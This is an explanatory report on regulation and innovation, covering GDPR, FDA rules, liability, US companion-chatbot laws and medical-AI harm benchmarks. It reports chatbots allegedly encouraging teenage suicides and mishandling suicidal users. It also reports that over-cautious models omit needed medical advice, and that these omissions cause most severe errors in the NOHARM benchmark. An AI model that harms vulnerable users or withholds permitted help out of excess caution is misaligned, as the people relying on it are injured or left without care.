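The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data and restricts how they can use it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concludes that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and reduced the arrival of new ones by 47%.

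Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may have mattered little. The new apps that were never released could matter more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently could not predict which apps would succeed, or the rule's cost would have discouraged only the failures. Janßen and colleagues infer that the missing apps included many that people would have used. In their model, the long-run benefit to users, after subtracting what they pay, falls by 32%.

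Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) object that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters. Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to eliminate a third of the apps.

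This objection is convincing for the figure on exits, but less so for the figure on new apps. Quarterly arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot easily explain. But the decline began in 2017, when developers may have been preparing for a law that the EU had already passed, or the market may have been filling up. The study cannot settle the question because it has no unaffected group for comparison. The law covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is.

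In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This more direct evidence makes it hard to argue that the law had no effect, but it cannot show how many of the missing apps the law explains. The model's estimate of a 32% loss is even less certain, and it leaves out any benefit from better privacy that users do not notice.

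### Markets left to large firms

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whether a company sells a hundred devices or a million. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needs premarket approval. A large company can spread such costs over more sales and reuse what it learned from earlier applications.

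The published version of Stern's study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), finds that small firms are less likely to be the first to enter a new device market. This may be because they struggle to pay for the longer review, but they may also lack money for the research itself. Rogers has stronger evidence, because he observed what happened when the rules changed. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, new submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50% among those with the most. The inexperienced firms started from a lower level, which exaggerates the difference.

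Clearer guidance of the kind Stern studied looks like a safer way to help small firms than exempting them. An exemption would reduce the loss of innovation, but a faulty implant injures a patient just as badly whoever made it. Small firms may also have less reason to be careful, since a company with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

### The case for permissionless innovation

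Some writers think these losses justify a general freedom to launch new technologies. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to experiment with them unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle, and it treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself. Under this principle, officials would count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and whoever proposes the restriction would bear the burden of proof, which is nearly the reverse of the Wingspread statement.

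Thierer argues, in part, that nobody can predict all the uses of a new technology, and that a rule based on the worst imaginable outcome will also prevent the best ones. If people are free to experiment, he says, they find out which dangers are real, and society can deal with those through lawsuits, existing laws against fraud, or new and narrower rules. The US government used similar reasoning in its 1997 framework for internet commerce.

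The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, has warned that precaution will slow progress in AI. ITIF (2022) presents the app study as evidence of the losses data protection causes, but the figure it cites, that the law forced more than a third of apps out of the market, is the least reliable in the study.

The research on drugs and devices supports the claim that strict rules can prevent useful products. It gives less support to allowing every product to launch by default. A later remedy does little for someone with an irreversible injury, and the benefits Rogers found came from devices the FDA had already observed for years.

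Remedies can discourage innovation too. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products injured patients, and many of them sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Suppliers of such materials then faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared changes in technologies that were more and less exposed to this risk. They found a large fall in innovation in medical implants but no significant effect on patents for the materials themselves. Implant innovation fell even though the new risk was to suppliers, presumably because suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers.

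This was an unusual shock, and ordinary lawsuits may do less damage. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, examined patients' lawsuits against leading device companies. After the lawsuits, both the sued companies and their competitors introduced fewer new products of the type involved. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies did not slow their patenting. Some of the missing products may have been ones that patients were better off without, which a count of new products does not measure.

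A fair estimate of what a safety rule costs should compare the rule with what would probably happen without it, including lawsuits and the fear of them.

### Whether protection can enlarge a market

Protection can also help innovators by giving buyers a reason to trust them. The economist George Akerlof explained why buyers may lack that trust in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using the example of second-hand cars, whose sellers know more about them than buyers do.

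Suppose that half the cars for sale are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $2,000 for a bad one, while owners would accept no less than $8,000 and $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell the difference will offer at most the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars would refuse, so only bad cars would remain, and the price would fall to $2,000 or less. Each good car that goes unsold is a lost gain of $2,000. An inspection that buyers trusted would bring the good cars back and be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

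Patients and doctors have a similar problem with a new implant. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, which then required less testing. They found signs that the stricter American tests gave buyers valuable information. In their model, which also accounts for delays and for fewer products reaching the market, US policy was about as strict as it should have been, and the EU would have gained from more testing. The result depends on the model, but it contradicts the idea that less testing is always better for the market.

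Rogers's results suggest the opposite. More firms entered the market after the FDA relaxed its review. If buyers had relied heavily on that review, demand should have weakened and fewer firms should have entered. The two studies may be compatible, because doctors already knew the devices in Rogers's study well and had less need of new tests.

The drug data are ambiguous. Average annual sales of a new chemical entity in its first years rose from about $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71. Doctors may have trusted the new drugs more, but companies may also have dropped the less promising ones, and inflation explains part of the rise. New drugs' total share of the market still fell sharply.

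Sellers can also earn trust through guarantees, brand names and independent reviews. These can work well for a car or a kettle, whose faults soon become obvious. They work less well for a drug, because a patient who recovers often cannot tell whether the drug helped, and one who falls ill years later may never suspect the drug. The case for official testing is therefore stronger for drugs than for most apps.

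### Evidence on AI rules

Advocates of AI regulation have used similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries need not choose between regulation and innovation. It cites the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed environmental standards can stimulate enough innovation to more than offset the cost of compliance. It also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth in digital assets. Digital assets are financial products, so the survey is weak evidence about AI, and investors who want clear rules do not necessarily want strict ones.

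Early research on the EU's AI Act has measured how developers respond to the law, but not how many products are lost because of it. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke (2026) searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for explicit references to the Act. They were rare, even though the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Some developers said they complied, some said users were responsible for complying, and others said the Act did not cover their model.

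These references may be rare because developers are ignoring the law, complying without mentioning it, or correctly concluding that it does not apply to them. The study cannot show whether anyone abandoned a model because of the Act, since an abandoned model would not appear on the site.

### What a regulator can estimate in advance

Before adopting a rule, a regulator can estimate its direct costs fairly well. Companies can report what similar tests have cost them, though they have a reason to exaggerate, and past applications show how long reviews take. The regulator can use these figures to calculate the cost of tied-up capital and, if a product already exists, how many people will have to wait for it. The regulator can also check how many firms are too small to afford the expense.

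The number of products that companies will never develop is much harder to forecast. For example, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that a typical medical device now takes 19 to 22 months to get a certificate under the EU's recent rules. That figure comes from an industry survey that nobody has independently audited, and the paper has only a model to estimate how these delays affect innovation.

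An official can still work out how large the hidden loss of innovation would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth €50 million a year and cost €20 million a year in compliance and delay. The rule would be worthwhile unless it also prevented new products worth more than €30 million a year. A loss that large may be implausible in a small, mature market but quite likely in a young one where a single product could help millions of people. If it is likely, the official should look for a cheaper way to get the same protection.

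Only later research can show how many products a rule prevented, and how much researchers can learn depends partly on how the rule is introduced. The GDPR applied to almost every app on the same day, so researchers had no good comparison group. A regulator can make the loss much easier to estimate by introducing a rule for some types of product a year or two before others, and by recording new products and firms in both groups from before the rule first applies. But people who use products in the later group wait longer for protection, so this is a poor choice where the suspected harm is severe.

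## Choosing the form of protection

A regulator with enough evidence to act still has to choose what to do. It can make companies inform people (disclosure), require particular features or behaviour (design and conduct standards), reserve an activity for qualified people (professional licensing), make companies get permission before selling a product (premarket approval), ban the product, or make companies pay for injuries it causes (liability). Each option requires different knowledge, and some are much easier than others to undo if the suspected harm turns out to be small.

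| Form | What the regulator must know | How it tends to fail | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which facts would change a decision, and whose | People don't read the information or can't act on it | Easy |
| Design and conduct standards | Which features cause harm and which safeguards work | Companies comply but the harm continues | Fairly easy, though companies can't recover what they spent on complying |
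| Professional licensing | What competence consists of, and where the activity begins and ends | Shortages, higher prices and unlicensed substitutes | Hard, because licence holders defend the system |
| Premarket approval | What evidence would show that benefits outweigh harms | Delay, and products that nobody develops | Possible for familiar products, but lost products seldom return |
| Ban | That no milder measure would be enough | People lose the benefits or switch to something worse | Simple in law, but a ban cuts off evidence that might justify lifting it |
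| Liability | Little in advance, but courts must establish the cause later | Victims can't prove the cause, or the company can't pay | Courts can adjust it case by case, but slowly |

Chatbots that act as companions or therapists are a good case for comparing these forms, because New York, Illinois and California chose different ones within about five months in 2025, based on much the same evidence.

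### When rules work better than liability

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when a government should set safety rules and when it should rely on lawsuits. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, considers four conditions:

1. Knowledge: liability is better if companies know more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it. Rules are better if the regulator knows more.
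2. Ability to pay: a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, which favours rules.
3. Chance of suit: rules are also better if victims are unlikely to sue, for example because the harm is spread thinly or appears years later.
4. Administrative cost: courts have work to do only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise every company. This favours liability.

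A simple calculation shows how the second and third conditions work. Suppose a safeguard costs c and reduces the probability of a harm H by d. The safeguard is worth having if c is less than dH. But a company that can pay at most A, and expects victims to sue successfully with probability q, will install it voluntarily only if

c < q × d × (the smaller of H and A)

A safeguard that costs $50,000 and reduces the probability of a $10 million harm by one percentage point prevents an expected $100,000 of harm, so the company should install it. But if victims would win damages in only 40% of cases, the safeguard saves the company just $40,000 in expected damages, and the company does better without it. If victims would always win but the company has only $3 million, the safeguard saves it $30,000. Courts can correct for a low chance that victims will win by awarding punitive damages, but these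 don't help when the company cannot pay them. Compulsory insurance might help in that case.

If a regulator required the safeguard, the company could have to spend $50,000 to prevent only $20,000 of expected harm, which would happen if the safeguard actually reduces the probability by only 0.2 percentage points. The company is more likely than the regulator to know this. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that either regulation or liability can be the better approach, and that using both is generally better still. A rule can set a minimum for companies that don't fear lawsuits, while the threat of lawsuits gives a company with an unusually dangerous product a reason to do more than the minimum.

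### What legislators knew about chatbots

The best-known evidence of harm came from individual deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods.

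These cases made it credible that a chatbot could contribute to a suicide, but could not show how often this happened. Surveys measured use instead of injury. Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. In a four-week experiment that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 adults, people who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

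The evidence on therapy was mixed too. A Stanford-led team reported in 2025 that chatbots sometimes answered messages from apparently suicidal users as if they were ordinary requests for information. The same year, Dartmouth researchers published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among people who used it, much more than among those on a waiting list. But staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could intervene, which most commercial apps don't offer. A waiting list is also an easy comparator to beat, though a realistic one for many people who can't find or afford a therapist.

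Companies had much better data than legislators. Two weeks after California passed its first chatbot law, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people a week. Only OpenAI could have produced this figure, though it does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, since suicidal people may turn to a chatbot for help.

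State governments had not studied the risks of AI closely. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports published by state committees on AI and found that they emphasised benefits over risks, which they usually discussed briefly and in general terms.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it did not first have to show that the companies' practices met its legal test for unfairness. Such an inquiry is easy to justify when the harm is poorly understood, but it protects nobody while it is under way. The FTC's earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years from the first orders to the final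 report.

Shavell's conditions favour liability in some cases and rules in others. Companies' superior knowledge favours liability, as does the ability of OpenAI or Google to pay damages, but one serious case could bankrupt a small developer. Parents who find a record of their child's conversations may well sue, whereas someone who slowly loses touch with friends probably won't. This suggests using lawsuits for the gravest injuries, and rules for small developers and for gradual harms if research confirms those harms are real.

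### Disclosure and crisis protocols

New York acted first, in May 2025, with a law that took effect that November. Companies that offer AI companions must remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person. The companies must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

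California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, resembles New York's law but lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. As first enacted, the law also required a company that knew a user was a minor to disclose that the user was talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

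Reminders that a chatbot is not human address deception, which was probably not the main problem. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Setzer knew his companion was not real, and that every conversation appeared below a notice that everything the characters said was made up. A person can know this and still become attached. Disclosure works best when people lack a fact that would change their decision, and there is little sign that these users did.

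A crisis protocol is a conduct standard, and it requires more knowledge because officials have to know which response helps. Raine's case is discouraging here too. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the family sued, the company had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Some form of referral protocol was thus already operating in the case that did most to persuade legislators to require one. The laws may still help users of smaller services that had no protocol.

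From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures won't measure whether the referrals helped, because a higher count could mean better detection, more users in distress or more false alarms.

### The end of a disclosure duty for health records

Requiring disclosure can be worthwhile even if ordinary users ignore the information, as long as someone else reads it. This was the main point of disagreement over a US rule on predictive tools in electronic health records. These tools estimate, for example, which hospital patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

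The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced the duty in a 2023 rule on certified health record software. HHS (2023) said the duty would let clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. The rule could have a wide reach, because 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors had certified records in 2021 (Federal Register, 2025). From January 2025, developers had to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supplied, including who funded it, what data it learned from, which patients it was for, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. They also had to manage each tool's risks.

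ONC, HHS's health technology office, abolished both duties in a rule it published on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC, when it proposed the rule, also said the descriptions had not been shown to be clinically useful.

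A large majority of public comments on the issue opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the descriptions were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not the clinicians treating patients. These staff could use the descriptions to reject a tool, or later to compare its performance with the developer's promises. ONC's first reason does not address this argument. Its third reason is incomplete, because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's definition of a medical device.

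It is unclear how much this change saves. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports total savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that covers the whole rule, which also removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria. The commenters explain how hospitals could use the descriptions but not how many patients benefited, and the duty lasted less than two years, which was hardly long enough to measure any benefit to patients.

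ONC published the repeal only ten months after proposing it, so disclosure was easy to reverse. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to check it.

### Replacing reminders with design standards

On 10 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law goes beyond reminders and replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Those rules had been in force for just over eight months, too short a time to evaluate them.

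Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must now either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that excludes children avoids most of the other duties. From July 2027, a company that admits them must:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, including severe psychological harm, and describe how it has reduced them
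- publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line
- turn off some features by default, including the chatbot's long-term memory of past conversations

The law also imposes time limits for minors, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

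These standards address the suspected causes of harm more directly than a reminder does. Long conversations and a lasting relationship distinguish a companion from a search engine, and limits on time and memory affect both. But legislators had to guess which limits would help. A chatbot that forgets everything may be less absorbing, but it may also fail to detect that a child's mood has been getting worse for weeks. The risk assessment is a sensible hedge against such mistakes because it makes each company look for dangers that legislators did not foresee. However, the company judges its own product first, so the quality of the audits matters.

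The age rule also affects adults. An app can usually rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system supplies, but someone using a chatbot in a web browser may have to submit to a facial age estimate or show identification. Adults who value their privacy may prefer the children's version. Because the law defines a companion by what it can do rather than by how a company markets it, the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

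### Reserving therapy for licensed professionals

Illinois used the existing licensing system for therapists. Its law, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and limits what they may delegate to AI. They may use AI for administrative work and, if the patient consents to being recorded, for tasks such as preparing notes. AI may not communicate with patients therapeutically or make independent treatment decisions, and a professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

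In effect, the law bans companies from selling automated therapy. Legislators did not need to know which chatbots were dangerous, because they could rely on the training requirements and disciplinary rules that already apply to therapists. But they had to define therapy, which is hard to distinguish from other conversation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

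The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with such laws. Another, Earkick, dropped its therapeutic language and described its product as a "chatbot for self care", which did not require changing its conversations with users. People in Illinois can also still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot not sold as therapy, so the law may have removed specialised products more effectively than the ones most people use. The law also does not increase the number of therapists. If a chatbot like Therabot proves safe without constant supervision, patients in Illinois will miss out on its benefits until legislators change the law.

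### Bans and premarket approval for chatbots

A broader California bill in 2025, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, warning that it could unintentionally amount to a total ban. He was probably right about its effect, because no developer can show that a chatbot capable of open conversation will never produce a harmful sentence. The bill's standard resembled the demand in the Wingspread commentary that makers vouch that their products are harmless.

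Premarket approval requires less than proof that a product is harmless. The FDA's device rules already cover chatbots sold as treatments, but when the agency's advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025, it had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI.

Woebot, a therapy chatbot that used mostly pre-written replies, closed its app in June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements while AI was changing faster than the agency could respond. General-purpose chatbots, which made no medical claims, remained available without FDA review. Requiring approval can therefore push users towards less tested substitutes if the requirement covers only companies that say they offer treatment. Extending it to every chatbot that people confide in would prevent this, but regulators would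 need to decide what a trial should measure for a product with thousands of uses.

### Licensing AI engineers

Another proposal would license the people who build AI. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argues that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors do to practise medicine. They would have to complete standardised training, demonstrate their competence and follow technical and ethical standards developed by the profession. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose the right to work.

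The argument for licensing engineers starts from the weaknesses of other forms of protection. Governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and plaintiffs have had little success in court against technology companies. Engineers have the expertise, but they follow the orders of employers who want to release products quickly. A licence would give them a reason to refuse those orders and a professional body to support them.

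Sharma's main example is the tools that developers built in 2020 to diagnose and predict COVID-19. There were hundreds, and some took less than four weeks to build, test and release. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using some. Competent engineers should have caught many of these errors, so the example does support some standard of training.

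The hospital example is weaker support for compulsory licences, because hospitals could have demanded proper tests regardless of who built the tools. Licensing also requires an agreed body of knowledge on which to test applicants. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest US society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it considered licences premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The national council that sets US engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. AI methods change faster than most software did then. AI also now writes much of the code at leading laboratories, which makes it harder to say whose competence a licence should certify.

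Responsibility is also more divided than in medicine. A doctor treats a particular patient, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to an AI model, and executives decide when to release it. A company could also avoid a licensing requirement by moving the work to a country that doesn't have one, or by building on a model that unlicensed developers have published.

The general record of licensing is discouraging too. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies, but with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11. Those studies covered many occupations, some far less dangerous than medicine. A narrower scheme might avoid several of these problems. It could, for example, require a qualified person to sign off the safety tests of AI used in hospitals. This would keep the most valuable part of Sharma's proposal, the power to refuse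 to sign, and the government would not have to decide who counts as an AI engineer.

### Liability for chatbots and other software

Lawsuits affected companion chatbots before most of the new rules applied. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Setzer family's case against Character.AI and Google to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI announced in October that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and did so by late November. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle this case and several others. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month under state consumer protection law.

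Liability thus seems to have contributed to a stricter limit than New York or California had imposed, although the company also faced the FTC's inquiry and proposals for new laws. Because the cases settled, no court issued a final judgment on whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the deaths. Other developers learned that such cases are expensive, but they still don't know what a court would consider safe enough.

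The European Union has made it easier to sue over software. Its original product liability directive, from 1985, made producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been careless, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. A new directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used online. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

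An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Several provisions make this easier:

- Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.
- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
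- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A company remains responsible for defects that arise after sale through its own updates, or because it failed to provide an update needed for safety.

These changes make a suit more likely to succeed, which is one of Shavell's conditions, and the rules on evidence reduce companies' advantage in knowing more about their products. The changes do less for harms that nobody yet understands. Unless a country has removed this defence, a company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. A developer that keeps updating its chatbot still controls it and so must keep up with new research, but under this defence it is not liable for a danger that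 no one could have discovered.

It is also uncertain how well the directive fits chatbots. Its preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book, so courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is merely information or the result of defective software.

#### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Liability also affects the professionals who use AI, sometimes in ways that make care worse. In a study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned adults to read different versions of a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports results for 652 participants:

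| Version of the case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags were false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but an AI warning raised the share of participants who found against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points. This gives radiologists a legal reason to agree with the software even when their own judgement is better. If half the warnings are false, always agreeing would lead to many unnecessary scans and treatments. The participants read a short summary and decided alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the exact percentages may differ in court.

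Hospitals can reduce this pressure by changing how radiologists use the software. In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's warning, but 53% did so if the radiologist had also read it before. Reading every scan twice takes time, though, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

Telling participants about false alarms had a larger effect, lowering the share who sided with the patient by 24 percentage points. A radiologist can use this defence only if someone has measured and disclosed the false alarm rate. After 28 December, developers will no longer have to provide 31 facts about predictive tools in certified health records, including how well the tools perform.

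## Measuring harm before release

A regulator needs some measure of the harm a product does to apply any standard of proof. Whoever designs a safety test has to decide what counts as harm, how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one, and whether omissions count. The designer also has to choose what to compare the product's harms with, such as those of a doctor, an existing product or doing nothing. Medical AI is a useful case because researchers have recently measured its harms in very different ways.

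NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), from a research group led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard, is a benchmark, or fixed set of test cases, that scores written medical advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE on patients at a Boston clinic. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five AI models to score another model's medical answers for harm.

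| Choice | NOHARM | Clinic study | Panel of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Medical harm that could follow from the advice | Grounds for stopping a chat, such as distress or possible clinical harm | Seven kinds, including false information, stereotyping, needless cost and loss of privacy |
| Severity | Mild errors count 1, moderate 8, severe 24 | No weights | Score from 0 to 1 for each kind; 0.4 on any of them makes an answer "critical" |
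| Comparator | Other AI systems, doctors and doing nothing | The clinic's doctors, for diagnoses and treatment plans only | None |
| Omissions | Count fully | Count if the supervising doctor notices them | Count in part, as incomplete information |

### How NOHARM scores advice

The cases come from Stanford, where primary care doctors can send a specialist a written question about a patient. The researchers chose 100 of these consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered each in ten ways to make 1,000 variants. They then asked eight AI models for good and bad suggestions in each case and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood count, prescribing a steroid or sending the patient to an emergency department.

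Twenty-nine physicians rated the actions, with three independently judging each one on a nine-point scale. They considered whether an action's expected benefits outweighed its expected harms and how severe the harm could be. They rated harms from omissions as well as from inappropriate actions.

The main score combines precision (P), the share of a system's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, with recall (R), the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Both are weighted by severity:

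Score = 2PR / (P + R)

A cautious system that says little tends to score poorly. One with a precision of 95% and a recall of 40% scores 0.56, while one with 80% on both scores 0.80.

Under NOHARM's weights, one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. NOHARM uses these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the systems, not because anyone had judged a severe injury to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a regulator who wants to compare harms with benefits needs weights that reflect how bad the injuries are. The choice of weights can also change which of two systems scores as more harmful. A system that makes two moderate errors scores as less harmful than one that makes a single severe error under NOHARM's weights (16 against 24), but as more harmful if mild, moderate and severe errors are weighted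 1, 3 and 5 (6 against 5).

Eight AI models generated the list of candidate actions, so the test may give no credit for a good action that none of them proposed.

### Why doing nothing scored worst

The researchers tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, the researchers also scored a policy of reassuring every patient and ordering no tests or treatment, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system.

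In the test, doing nothing looks almost perfect if the do-no-harm principle covers only harmful acts, but it is the most dangerous option if the principle also covers omissions. A regulator who measures only the bad advice a system gives would miss most of the severe errors and could favour a system that withholds useful advice.

In an earlier version of the study, the AI systems too were safest at a middling level of restraint, where they avoided most doubtful recommendations but still made enough useful ones. When the researchers changed GPT-5's instructions to make it less restrained, its advice became safer. The same change made the advice of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less restrained to begin with, more dangerous. A guardrail that makes a model more cautious can therefore increase harm if the model is already cautious enough.

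The 37% figure does not show that AI advice is better than what patients would otherwise get. Each case began with a doctor who thought the patient needed a specialist, and the researchers selected clinically significant cases, so doing nothing was bound to look bad. It would look much better in a sample of common colds. Patients without AI also usually have a doctor. The earlier version compared AI systems with ten internists who worked without AI, and found that some systems gave safer advice. The internists are a higher standard than doing nothing, though still a lower one than the specialists the doctors had consulted.

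The right comparator depends on what the product will replace. A chatbot for people who cannot get an appointment could reasonably be compared with no care, or with an internet search. If a hospital wants to use the same chatbot to replace specialist consultations, the comparator should be a specialist.

### Potential harm and actual injury

No patient received the advice in the test. Before a bad recommendation can injure anyone, a doctor has to act on it, later checks have to miss it, and the patient has to suffer the possible consequence. Suppose a system makes a potentially severe error in 10% of cases. If doctors act on half of these errors, later checks miss a fifth of the rest, and a quarter of the remaining patients are injured, the injury rate is

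0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0025, or 1 patient in 400.

These last three figures are invented, and the real ones would differ between hospitals and for omissions. Omitting a blood test does no harm if the doctor would have ordered it anyway, but may do a lot of harm if the doctor has come to rely on the software. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly notes that most recent comparisons of AI with physicians use written cases and so do not establish safety in real care.

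Written cases also don't test whether a system notices missing information. A safe system would have to, because patients and busy doctors often leave out something important. In 61% of the NOHARM cases, reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details, so that each case contained enough information to answer.

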